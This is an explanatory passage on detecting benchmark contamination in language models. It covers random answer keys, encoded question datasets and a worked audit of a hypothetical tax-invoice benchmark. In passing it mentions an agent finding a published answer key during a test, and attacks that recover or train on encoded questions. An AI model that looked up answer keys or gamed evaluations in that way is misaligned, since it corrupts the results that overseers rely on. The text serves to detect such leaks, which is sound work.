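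Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions with two correct answers each, and the key lists one of the two at random. A clean model that solves every question will match the key about half the time, so the ceiling on its expected score is 50%. Its actual score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 points. A clean model has less than a 0.1% chance of scoring 55% or higher, so such a score would be strong evidence that the key had leaked. The same check can detect an agent that finds the published key during the test.

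A leak can go unnoticed if the model would otherwise score well below the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 50%, and a model that can solve 80% of the questions scores about 40% without contamination. If it memorises the answers to a tenth of the questions, its score rises to 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 40 = 46%, which is still below the ceiling.

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the alarm threshold is a score of 52.6%. The model's expected score reaches this only when it has memorised about 21% of the key. For a model that can solve every question, memorising 5% of the key is enough.

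The random key also makes models harder to compare. True accuracies of 80% and 90% become scores of about 40% and 45%, and it takes roughly eight times as many questions to tell the models apart. The benchmark's authors can avoid this by scoring answers privately against the full list of correct ones, but then everyone else depends on them for precise results. Many questions have only one correct answer, and changing them to allow two could alter what they test.

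### Questions that models can answer but not train on

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose contamination-resistant datasets that would contain no readable questions. When a language model processes a question, it stores numbers called keys and values for each token at every layer and uses them to generate later tokens. Benchmark authors would publish these numbers, along with the model's internal state for the final token just before the last layer. The answers would remain in plain text.

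Standard training can't use these numbers because a model learns by predicting each token of a text from the tokens before it. The scheme works only if the text is impractical to recover from the numbers and the encoded questions produce nearly the same answers as the originals, even after evaluators translate the numbers for other models.

The most obvious drawback is storage. For Llama 2 7B, 100,000 tokens of text take up about 50 GB in this form. Al-Lawati and colleagues expect that compression and dropping less useful tokens could reduce this to about 350 MB. They estimate that MMLU would need about 3.7 GB.

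The format would protect better against accidental copying than against deliberate cheating. Other researchers have recovered text from the stored numbers, mainly in models with an older attention design. An easier attack might be to load the numbers and ask the model to repeat the question. A developer could also keep the numbers fixed and train the model to produce the published answers.

The method also stops readers from checking the questions for mistakes, which is a serious loss given the errors in FrontierMath. It doesn't suit most agent benchmarks, because an agent's actions change what it sees next. The method therefore offers little help with answers found during a test.

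### One benchmark, three verdicts

A hypothetical benchmark has 1,500 questions, each asking for the tax due on a made-up invoice. Its creators publish 1,000 questions chosen at random and withhold the other 500. A year later, a developer reports that a new model scores 81% on the public questions without tools. The developer also searches the model's training data and finds copies of 60 public questions with their answers.

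An auditor then tests the model on both sets. The last two rows come from a router-worker audit:

| Test | Public questions (%) | Withheld questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.0 | 80.0 |
| New wording | 78.0 | 77.6 |
| Tax rate deleted | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| One intact message | 70.0 | 69.0 |
| Nine damaged messages | 74.0 | 73.0 |

The benchmark is contaminated for this model by the provenance standard, because 60 of its 1,000 items were in the training data. Those copies probably made little difference to the score. If the model remembered all 60 answers and would otherwise have got 80% of them right, the copies added 0.06 × (100 − 80) = 1.2 points.

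The benchmark passes the performance standard. The model scored one point higher on the public questions than on the withheld ones, with a margin of error of 4.3 points. The data are therefore consistent with an advantage of up to 5.3 points, so a buyer who needs more precision would want a larger withheld set.

The model scored four points higher with nine damaged messages than with one intact message, both on the public questions and on the withheld ones, which it can't have seen. The gain probably came from having several messages to compare, so the auditor shouldn't treat it as a sign of memory. By Song and colleagues' standard, though, the benchmark looks contaminated. If 90 answers to the public questions changed from wrong to right and 50 from right to wrong, the sign test gives a p-value of about 0.001.

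The other tests also show little sign of memory. Rewording lowered the score by 3.0 points on the public questions and 2.4 on the withheld ones, so only 0.6 points of the drop could reflect memory of the published wording. With the tax rate deleted, the model answered 12% of the public questions correctly and 11% of the withheld ones. By the formula for deletion tests, it remembered about (0.12 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11) = 1% of the public questions, but sampling error could easily account for that.

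The auditor still needs to know how large a leak these tests could miss. Suppose the auditor trains a similar open model on 200 random public questions, a fifth of the set, and compares it with a copy trained on unrelated text. The leaked questions raise accuracy by 24 points on those 200 and by 4 points on all the others, including the withheld ones. The public score rises by 0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 4 = 8 points, but the gap between the public and withheld scores grows by only 4. With samples of this size, the auditor would detect a four-point gap only about 45% of the time.

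If a real leak spread in the same way, the inflation would be twice the gap, and the largest inflation not ruled out would rise from 5.3 points to about 10.6. The developer's search suggests a much smaller effect, but it covered only copies and could have missed rewordings. Some of the spread might also be ordinary learning about invoices, and a test on a related benchmark could help show whether this is so.

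The developer could report that the model, without tools, scored 81.0% on the public questions and 80.0% on the withheld ones, and that 60 of the public questions were found in the training data. The report should add that exposure is unlikely to have inflated the score by more than about 5 points if it helped only with the public questions, but could have inflated it by about 11 points if it also helped with the withheld ones, as in the planted leak. Readers who disagree about what counts as contamination could then apply their own standard to these figures.
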